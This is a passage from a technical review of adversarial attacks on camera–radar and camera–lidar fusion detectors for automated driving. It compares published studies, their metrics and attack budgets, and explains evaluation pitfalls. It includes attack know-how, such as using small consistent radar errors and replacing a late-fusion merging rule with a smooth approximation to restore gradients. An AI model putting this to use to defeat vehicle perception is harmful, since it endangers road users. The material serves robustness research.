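The published scores of the camera-only detectors support this, but they also make the radar result less impressive. The camera-only detector PGD scores 0.360 on the test set, so radar adds only 0.020 to RADIANT, and the wrong distances removed 0.015 of that. CRN fell from 0.575 to 0.530. Its closest comparison is BEVDepth, the camera-only detector it builds on, which scores 0.520 with the same image backbone. In both cases the perturbation cancelled most of the benefit of radar, but the detector still did slightly better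 than the camera-only one. By contrast, the road patch against camera–lidar BEV fusion reduced performance by far more than the camera had contributed.

A 200% error is also easy to filter out. If a car is 30 meters away and the radar reports 90, RADIANT will not match the point to the camera's box, and it keeps the camera's distance. An error of a few meters might pass. The formula above then uses only the radar's distance as soon as one radar match has enough confidence. An attacker who knew the design would probably choose small, consistent errors over large ones, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

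Other camera-first designs have similar weaknesses. *CenterFusion* (2020) defines a region of space from a camera box and its estimated distance, then uses the closest radar point inside it. A single false point in the near part of that region would replace the genuine measurement, however many genuine points lay behind it.

### Blurring one camera out of six

The detection losses level off at suspiciously similar scores. Vertical motion blur lowered RADIANT's score to 0.290 at the weakest setting and to 0.272 at both the middle and strongest settings. RADIANT also ended between 0.270 and 0.273 under six of the other seven camera perturbations. Most of CRN's final scores lie between 0.352 and 0.358.

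Zhou and colleagues altered only the front camera's images, but nuScenes scores objects all around the vehicle, and the other five cameras kept working. Once the front image is useless, more blur can do no further damage. This may partly explain why moderate blur did nearly as much harm as strong blur.

Kim and colleagues' tests with missing cameras help check this explanation. When they removed one random camera from BEVDepth, its average precision for cars fell from 49.4 to 41.1 out of 100, a loss of 17%, or about one sixth. With three cameras missing, it lost half. The score falls roughly in proportion to the share of the surroundings that the cameras no longer cover. For the front camera to cause a 25% loss, it would have to account for a quarter of the score, which is plausible because it faces along the road.

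CRN fits the pattern less well. When Kim and colleagues removed one camera, it lost only 9% of its average precision for cars because its radar made up for part of the loss. But that test covered only cars, which radar detects relatively well, and a missing image may be easier to handle than a blurred one that still produces features.

The front-camera explanation is therefore likely but unproven. Blurring all six cameras, or scoring the objects in front separately, would show whether it is right. If it is, the 25% figure greatly understates the damage, because the detectors lost nearly all their detections in the direction of travel.

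Blurring only one camera would also undermine Zhou and colleagues' claim that camera perturbations affect depth estimation far more severely than object detection. A depth model processes one camera's image at a time, so the blur would cover all of its visual input, while the detectors would still have five clean images.

### Depth errors and the fusion label

For the depth models, the study reports the mean absolute error in meters. Errors on clean images range from 0.83 to 2.38 meters, so the table shows each model's error at the strongest setting divided by its error on clean images. Zhou and colleagues list two results for RC-PDA, probably because it has two versions with different second-stage networks.

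| Camera perturbation | RC-PDA (two versions) | Cam&mmWave | DORN with radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 2.3 / 1.9 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| Median blur | 2.9 / 2.3 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| Bilateral blur | 2.4 / 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Vertical motion blur | 2.7 / 2.2 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Horizontal motion blur | 2.3 / 1.9 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Radial motion blur | 3.4 / 2.8 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Rotational motion blur | 2.9 / 2.8 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
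| Extra lens | 2.1 / 1.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

The fusion stage explains very little of these results, because the two middle-fusion models, Cam&mmWave and RC-PDA, differ so much from each other. Under Gaussian blur, DORN's error doubled while Cam&mmWave's rose more than fivefold, which seems to favor DORN's late feature fusion. That advantage nearly disappears under vertical motion blur, and under rotational blur DORN did slightly worse than Cam&mmWave. RC-PDA did about as well as DORN under Gaussian blur and clearly better under rotational blur.

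Differences in how the models handle radar may explain more. Cam&mmWave can reduce the influence of bad radar data but not of bad image features, and it has only one radar sweep to rely on when the image is bad. DORN has five sweeps, and its radar lines stay in place when the image is blurred. In RC-PDA and Cam&mmWave, a bad image can also undermine good radar data, because the image determines which pixels receive each radar distance. RC-PDA was still fairly robust, so this weakness alone cannot be enough to make a model fragile. The models' image networks also differ, and nobody has separated these possible causes.

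Some of the study's summary figures apply only to its weakest model. Zhou and colleagues write that the mildest vertical motion blur increased depth error by 251%, but that is the result for Cam&mmWave. The same blur increased DORN's error by 104% and RC-PDA's by 48% or 37%, depending on the version.

Perturbing the radar distances affected the three depth models by similar amounts. At a 200% perturbation, the depth error grew by 21% in RC-PDA, 17% in DORN and 13% in Cam&mmWave. Removing 70% of the radar points or adding 50% false ones increased the error by no more than about 4%.

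Zhou and colleagues included no early-fusion model because they found none with public code, but Lo and Vandewalle had trained DORN with both early fusion, which adds radar as an extra input channel, and late fusion, which concatenates features. On clean data, the late version was slightly better, with a root-mean-square error of 5.19 meters against 5.35. Blurring the images for both versions would be a cleaner test of whether the fusion point matters, because nearly everything else about them is the same.

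### Losing a whole sensor

None of the five models merges the results of independent camera and radar detectors, so the study does not test late fusion in the strict sense. Kim and colleagues' experiment offers some indirect evidence about late fusion because it includes both single-sensor and fused detectors. The table shows average precision for cars, out of 100, when a sensor type fails completely. BEVFusion in the table is a camera–radar version that Kim and colleagues built for comparison.

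| Detector | All its sensors working | No cameras | No radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRN | 68.8 | 12.8 | 43.8 |
| BEVFusion, camera and radar | 63.9 | 14.3 | 34.4 |
| BEVDepth, camera only | 49.4 | 0 | 49.4 |
| CenterPoint, radar only | 30.6 | 30.6 | 0 |

Both fused detectors depend more on their cameras than on radar, in line with Zhou and colleagues' account. But radar matters more than the mild effect of their perturbations suggests. Removing 70% of the radar points reduced CRN's mAP by 3%, while removing all of them reduced its average precision for cars by 36%.

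With one sensor gone, the fused detectors did worse than a detector that had never used that sensor. CRN scored 43.8 without radar, below the 49.4 of the camera-only BEVDepth, and 12.8 without cameras, below the 30.6 of a radar-only detector. A system with separate camera and radar detectors could still get the higher score in each case, but it would need to recognize which sensor had failed. Otherwise, it would have to accept objects from either detector, which would mean more false detections.

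The advantage would be limited mostly to cars. Kim and colleagues list a radar-only detector with an mAP of only 0.049 over all ten nuScenes classes, so a separate radar detector could seldom detect a pedestrian that the camera misses. They also criticize earlier systems that merged finished camera and radar detections for making poor use of the complementary data and for their limited accuracy. A missing sensor is also an easier problem than a sensor that delivers plausible but false data.

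Zhou and colleagues suggest keeping the fused network but letting it reduce the weight of either sensor, with a camera-only or mainly radar-based mode for severe failures. One warning sign would be the disagreement between the two distance estimates, relative to their uncertainties:

$$e = \frac{|d_{\text{camera}} - d_{\text{radar}}|}{\sigma_{\text{camera}} + \sigma_{\text{radar}}}$$

If the camera estimates 40 meters with an uncertainty of 2, and the radar 30 meters with an uncertainty of 1, then *e*, the difference between the estimates divided by the sum of their uncertainties, is about 3.3. One proposal for finding out which sensor is wrong is to compare both estimates with a prediction from earlier frames. The proposed system has not been built or tested.

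### Perturbations without an optimizer

Zhou and colleagues do not tailor any of their perturbations to the model, though they call them black-box attacks. A Gaussian blur changes the image in the same way whichever network processes it, and the radar changes do not target the points that matter most to a detection. The results are therefore of little use for estimating the worst an attacker could do.

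No one seems to have published an attack optimized against a complete camera–radar detector, or a test of how a driver-assistance system with separate camera and radar detectors behaves under attack. The nearest work is *Malicious attacks against multi-sensor fusion in autonomous driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024), which studied attacks on fusion of lidar, camera and radar. Earlier research had covered only single sensors or camera–lidar pairs. Because the fusion systems in the 2024 study also use lidar, the results don't show what radar alone can contribute when the camera fails.

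## Why the findings are hard to compare and generalize

No camera–radar study has tested late fusion, and the camera–lidar studies cover it only partly. Khan and colleagues found few attacks on fusion in their review and call fusion the least examined target in driving perception.

### Which designs researchers have attacked

The table sorts the main attacks by fusion design and by what the attacker changes. "Range points" are radar points in the last two rows and lidar points elsewhere. Entries marked 2020 come from *Towards Robust Sensor Fusion in Visual Perception* (Wang, Wu and Vorobeychik, 2020), the first version of the matched experiment. The 2022 version reversed its conclusion. A dash marks a combination that none of these studies tested. The table omits delay attacks and color–thermal detectors.

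| Design | Camera pixels | Camera patch or sticker | Range points moved | Range points added or removed | Both sensors at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-level | Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022: white-box, black-box | Wang and colleagues, 2020: white-box | 2020: white-box; 2022: white-box, black-box | – | Wang and colleagues, 2020: white-box; Khan and colleagues: black-box |
| Point decoration | – | Cheng and colleagues: white-box | – | – | – |
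| Cascaded | – | – | – | Hallyburton and colleagues: black-box; Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues: black-box | Abdelfattah and colleagues: white-box |
| Feature-level, including BEV | Zhu, Zhang and colleagues: white-box | Cheng and colleagues: white-box; Zhu, Zhang and colleagues: white-box | Zhu, Zhang and colleagues: white-box | Hallyburton and colleagues: black-box; Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues: black-box | Tu and colleagues, Abdelfattah and colleagues, Cui and colleagues: white-box |
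| Late feature fusion | Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022: white-box, black-box | Wang and colleagues, 2020: white-box | 2020: white-box; 2022: white-box, black-box | – | Wang and colleagues, 2020: white-box |
| Late fusion | – | – | – | Hallyburton and colleagues: black-box; Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues: black-box | Cao, Wang and colleagues: white-box |
| Camera–radar, feature-level and late feature fusion | Zhou and colleagues: black-box | – | Zhou and colleagues: black-box | Zhou and colleagues: black-box | – |
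| Camera–radar, input-level and late fusion | – | – | – | – | – |

No study in the table measured the merged output of a late-fusion camera–lidar system under a camera-only attack, which is where late fusion should do best.

Attacker knowledge also varies with the type of attack. Most of the camera attacks are white-box, while every attack that adds or removes points is black-box. The camera may therefore look like the weaker sensor in these results partly because most of its attackers know the network.

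A filled cell in the table can rest on very little evidence. The cell for point decoration, for example, rests on one model, PointAugmenting, in two recordings. Cheng and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues also required models to have public code, so the table partly reflects what research groups release and may not match what carmakers install.

### Equal strength on two sensors

Attack strength has no common unit across sensors. Researchers may measure camera attacks in brightness steps or patch area, and lidar attacks in meters of movement or number of false points.

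Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by 8 of 255 brightness steps and move each lidar point by 0.3 meters. The camera attack is stronger as a share of the sensor's usable range, at 3.1% against 0.5% for a lidar with a usable range of 60 meters. But the lidar attack is stronger relative to ordinary measurement noise. If the noise is 2 brightness steps for the camera and 2 centimeters for the lidar (illustrative values), the lidar attack is 15 times the noise and the camera attack is 4 times.

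Wang and colleagues note that an image attack must stay within valid pixel values, while a lidar attack can move points any distance unless the scanner's range or physical plausibility is taken into account. In one of their comparisons, the image attack used a sticker covering half of the car's bounding box, and the lidar attack could move any point by up to 5 meters along each axis, which is longer than most cars. The lidar attack still fooled their fused classifiers in at most 6% of cases. Nobody has defined what makes an image attack and a lidar attack equally strong, so this result doesn't show how the two sensors would compare under equally strong attacks.

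Comparing attack strengths can mislead even when they are given in the same unit. In Cheng and colleagues' simulator test, a half-meter square on a car lowered the car's score in DeepInteraction by 79% at 5 meters and by 4% at 15 meters, where the patch fills about a ninth as many pixels. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by not comparing strengths across their perturbations, since the size of a blur filter and the focal length of an extra lens have no common scale.

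A workable convention would be to calibrate each budget on a single-sensor detector. Researchers could find the pixel change that halves a camera-only detector's mAP and the point movement that halves a lidar-only detector's mAP, then apply both to the fused systems. The budgets would still depend on which two detectors they picked, but that choice would be explicit. None of the studies in the table set its budgets this way.

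### Several rankings from one study

The robustness ranking of the seven detectors that Cheng and colleagues tested depends on the measure. In the table, 1 is the most robust and 7 is the least. The mAP columns show results for the patch on the road, and the score columns show results for the patch on the car.

| Detector | Remaining mAP | Share of mAP lost | Remaining score of the car | Share of score lost |
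|---|---|---|---|---|
| UVTR | 1 | 1–3 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepInteraction | 2 | 1–3 | 5 | 5 |
| TransFusion | 3 | 1–3 | 7 | 6 |
| PointAugmenting | 4 | 4–5 | 3 | 2 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| BEVFormer | 6 | 4–5 | 6 | 7 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 7 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

BEVFusion-MIT ranks second to last by the share of mAP lost but first by both score measures. The rankings differ partly because the attack changed, but two measures of the same attack can also produce different rankings. The road patch cut BEVFusion-MIT's mAP by 38% and BEVFormer's by only about 1%. BEVFusion-MIT still had the higher mAP under attack, 0.553 against 0.514, because its mAP was so much higher without the patch. An engineer who wants the better detector under attack would therefore choose BEVFusion-MIT, although a researcher measuring the patch's damage would call BEVFormer more robust.

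The nuScenes benchmark scores detectors by mAP and by NDS, which combines mAP with errors in properties such as position and size. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the strongest Gaussian blur cut mAP by about 25% for both RADIANT and CRN, but it cut NDS by only 15% for RADIANT and 13% for CRN. The same blur would look little more than half as harmful in a paper that reported only NDS.

Success rate and average precision conflict most sharply in the 2020 sticker tests. Against the YOLOv3 detectors, the attack's success rates of 75% for late feature fusion and 92% for input-level fusion suggest a clear difference. But average precision for cars fell from about 0.60 to 0.068 and 0.005, respectively, so both detectors had practically stopped working.

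In another test, Wang and colleagues switched off the camera input of the late-feature-fusion detector. Its average precision dropped to 0.055, yet the attack success rate was zero. The team counted an attack as successful only if no box overlapped the car ahead by at least 10%, and the detector was producing ten times as many boxes as usual, so apparently at least one always overlapped enough.

Counting whether any attack works can instead hide differences between detectors. By that measure, nearly all of Hallyburton and colleagues' detectors were close to 100% vulnerable.

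### Weak attacks and robust detectors

An attack can fail because the system resists it or because the search for a good attack was poor. The 2020 experiment suggests a poor search. An attacker who controls both sensors can always leave the lidar alone, so the best joint attack must succeed at least as often as the best sticker. But against the VGG classifier with input-level fusion, the joint attack succeeded in 53% of cases and the sticker alone in 64%. For ResNet, the figures were 35% and 39%. The joint search missed attacks that the same team had found by changing the camera image alone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may not be the best one for attacking several sensors.

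Restricting where a patch can go has a similar effect. DeepInteraction seemed immune to a patch on the road. Cheng and colleagues then tried an older method that optimizes a patch's position and pattern together. This attack changed the same number of pixels and disrupted DeepInteraction's detections in a single image. The resulting patch lay across moving objects and background, so nobody could print and place it. DeepInteraction therefore resists patches on the road, but not every camera attack of that size.

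Late fusion adds a difficulty of its own, which is that its merging step can block the gradient. Suppose the step accepts a car only if the camera and lidar boxes overlap by at least half. If *o* is the overlap, the rule is

$$m(o)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } o\ge 0.5\\ 0 & \text{if } o<0.5\end{cases}$$

Suppose the boxes overlap by 0.80 and a small change to a patch reduces this to 0.79. The new patch is better for the attacker, but the rule still outputs 1. The rule's slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, so the gradient doesn't show which patch is better, and an optimizer that relies on it makes no progress. A researcher who stopped after this failed attack would report that the system is robust.

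An adaptive attacker can replace the rule with a smooth approximation during optimization and use the real one only for the final test:

$$\tilde m(o)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(o-0.5)}}$$

With *k* = 10, the same small change lowers the value from 0.953 to 0.948. This tiny difference gives the optimizer a direction, and repeated steps can push the overlap below the threshold. Cao, Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to the grid cells of Apollo's lidar detectors.

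The attacker's goal also has to suit the rule. A patch can defeat this rule by moving the camera box far enough that the match fails, even if the camera detector still sees the car. A patch optimized purely to lower the detector's confidence could miss this weakness completely.

Recent work by Cui and colleagues isolates the effect of a blocked gradient. BEVFormer carries a memory *h* from earlier frames into the current one. If *c* stands for the colors of their traffic cone and *x* for the current image, the attack loss *L* depends on the colors in two ways:

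$$\frac{dL}{dc}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\frac{dx}{dc}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\frac{dh}{dc}$$

The second term describes how the cone's appearance in earlier images affects the current detection. When the team dropped this term but kept the detector and the image history the same, the attack became weaker. The detector looked more robust only because the gradient was less complete.

The cone's shape could not be optimized with gradients because the simulated sensors and the detectors include discrete steps. Instead, the attack used the best of a set of predefined shapes. The reported success rates for shape attacks are therefore lower limits, since a shape outside the set might have worked better.

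A convincing test of late fusion would attack the complete system, using a smooth substitute for the merging rule, then attack each detector separately and run a gradient-free search. It would count a scene as safe only if all of these attacks failed. None of the studies in the table did this for a late-fusion system.

### How the lidar data reach the network

Fusion designs often differ in how they represent lidar data, and this difference alone can change the result. For example, AVOD's overhead map may make it more vulnerable to moved lidar points than the YOLOv4 networks, which use interpolated depth maps.

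The same movement of a point can affect an overhead map and a depth map differently. In an overhead map with 10-centimeter cells, a point that moves 0.3 meters lands three cells away. In a depth map, a point 30 meters away that moves 0.3 meters along the line of sight stays in the same pixel, whose value changes from 30.0 to 30.3 meters. If the neighboring point moves 0.3 meters the other way, an interpolated pixel halfway between them keeps its original depth.

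The explanation is plausible, but AVOD also differs from YOLOv4 in most other respects. A proper test would feed each version of the data to the same network. Until someone runs that test, comparing a network that adds depth to the image with one that fuses on an overhead grid cannot separate the effect of the fusion point from the effect of the representation.

The 2020 classifiers had this problem too. The input-level versions used a depth map, while the late-feature-fusion versions passed the raw points to a lidar network called PointNet. PointNet on its own was extremely vulnerable once points could move by 1 meter, but the classifiers that joined it to a camera network were almost impossible to attack through the lidar. This may owe little to fusion. Adding lidar had barely changed the late classifiers' accuracy (0.977 with and without it for VGG, and 0.970 against 0.969 for ResNet),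 so they may have relied on lidar too little for an attack on it to change their decisions.

### Sixty-six cars and one training run

The 2020 test of the YOLOv3 detectors used only 66 cars, so it is reasonable to ask whether late feature fusion looked better by luck. Treating the two results as independent samples, the difference divided by its standard error is

$$\frac{0.92-0.75}{\sqrt{\frac{0.92\times 0.08}{66}+\frac{0.75\times 0.25}{66}}}\approx\frac{0.17}{0.063}\approx 2.7$$

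If the two designs were equally vulnerable, a gap this large would appear in about 7 of every 1,000 such tests. The samples were not independent, because both networks faced the same cars, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. The attack failed on about 17 cars with late feature fusion and about 5 with input-level fusion. Even in the least favorable case, where these were all different cars, the gap would be about 2.6 standard errors. The two classifier pairs each show a gap of about 2.2 standard errors in the same direction.

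The calculation accounts for chance differences in which cars were in the test, but not for chance differences in training. An experiment in the same paper suggests this omission may matter. Wang and colleagues retrained the classifiers with feature dropout, which randomly replaces one sensor's features with zeros so that the network learns to work without them, and then repeated the sticker attack. The table shows the attack's success rate in percent.

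| Classifier and training | Input-level fusion | Late feature fusion |
|---|---|---|
| VGG, ordinary | 64 | 45 |
| VGG, feature dropout | 56 | 62 |
| ResNet, ordinary | 39 | 22 |
| ResNet, feature dropout | 22 | 20 |

The advantage of late feature fusion disappeared in ResNet and slightly reversed in VGG, although the fusion point stayed the same. The team did not repeat this experiment with the YOLOv3 detectors. At least for the classifiers, the training method mattered about as much as the design, and training only one network per design cannot separate their effects.

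The YOLOv3 detectors may have differed for a related reason. Switching off the lidar lowered average precision from 0.603 to 0.345 with late feature fusion, but only from 0.607 to 0.606 with input-level fusion. The input-level network had learned to rely almost entirely on the camera, so its weakness against a sticker is not surprising. Another training run or dataset might have produced an input-level network that used its lidar.

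### From one recording to a moving vehicle

A test on many frames can cover few independent cases, because consecutive frames of one recording are nearly identical. The 245 frames on which Cheng and colleagues tested the road patch are closer to one independent case than to 245.

Tests of patch placement show how unstable results from one scene can be. With a larger patch 8 meters ahead, BEVFusion-PKU lost 84% of its average precision for cars, trucks, buses and trailers. With the patch at 8.5 meters, it lost 3%. Turning the patch by 5 degrees at 8 meters reduced the loss to less than 1%. Overall mAP still fell by 66% to 71% in all three cases, because other classes, such as barriers and bicycles, lost more precision when those four lost less. The overall effect seems reliable within the scene, but conclusions about a particular class could change with small shifts in the patch's position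 or angle.

Cui and colleagues used a better sampling approach, with 919 placements of their cone across 436 scenes in one comparison and separate data for designing, selecting and testing the attack. However, their results cover only one kind of object, which they inserted digitally.

An error in one frame is also weak evidence that a vehicle would crash. Cui and colleagues score the cone by the most confident traffic-cone detection within 1 meter of its true position. If the detector places the cone 1.2 meters from that position or labels it a barrier, the score is zero and the attack counts as a success, even though a vehicle might well brake in either case.

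The timing of the errors matters as much as their number. Suppose a patch hides a car in 20 of 40 frames recorded over four seconds. If it hides the car in every second frame, a tracker can bridge the gaps. If it hides the car in the last 20 frames, a vehicle at 30 km/h travels about 17 meters without detecting it. Both cases have the same miss rate and could have the same average score. Khan and colleagues list short-term evaluation and the lack of real-world tests among the main gaps in the field.

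Distance also limits the road patch, which had almost no effect from 10 meters away. A moving vehicle would normally have detected and tracked nearby pedestrians before getting close enough for the patch to work. Cheng and colleagues consider stationary or slow traffic the more realistic danger, for example when a vehicle stops behind another at a junction and then sets off without detecting it. They did not test the attack on an actual automated vehicle, citing cost and safety.

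Hallyburton and colleagues followed the attack's effects through to control commands, but they calculated those commands from a recording. The commands matched the original drive until Apollo braked for the false object. After that, a real vehicle's sensors would have recorded a different scene, and the attacker would have had to adjust the false points to match. The test therefore does not show whether the attacker could have kept Apollo braking as the vehicle slowed down.
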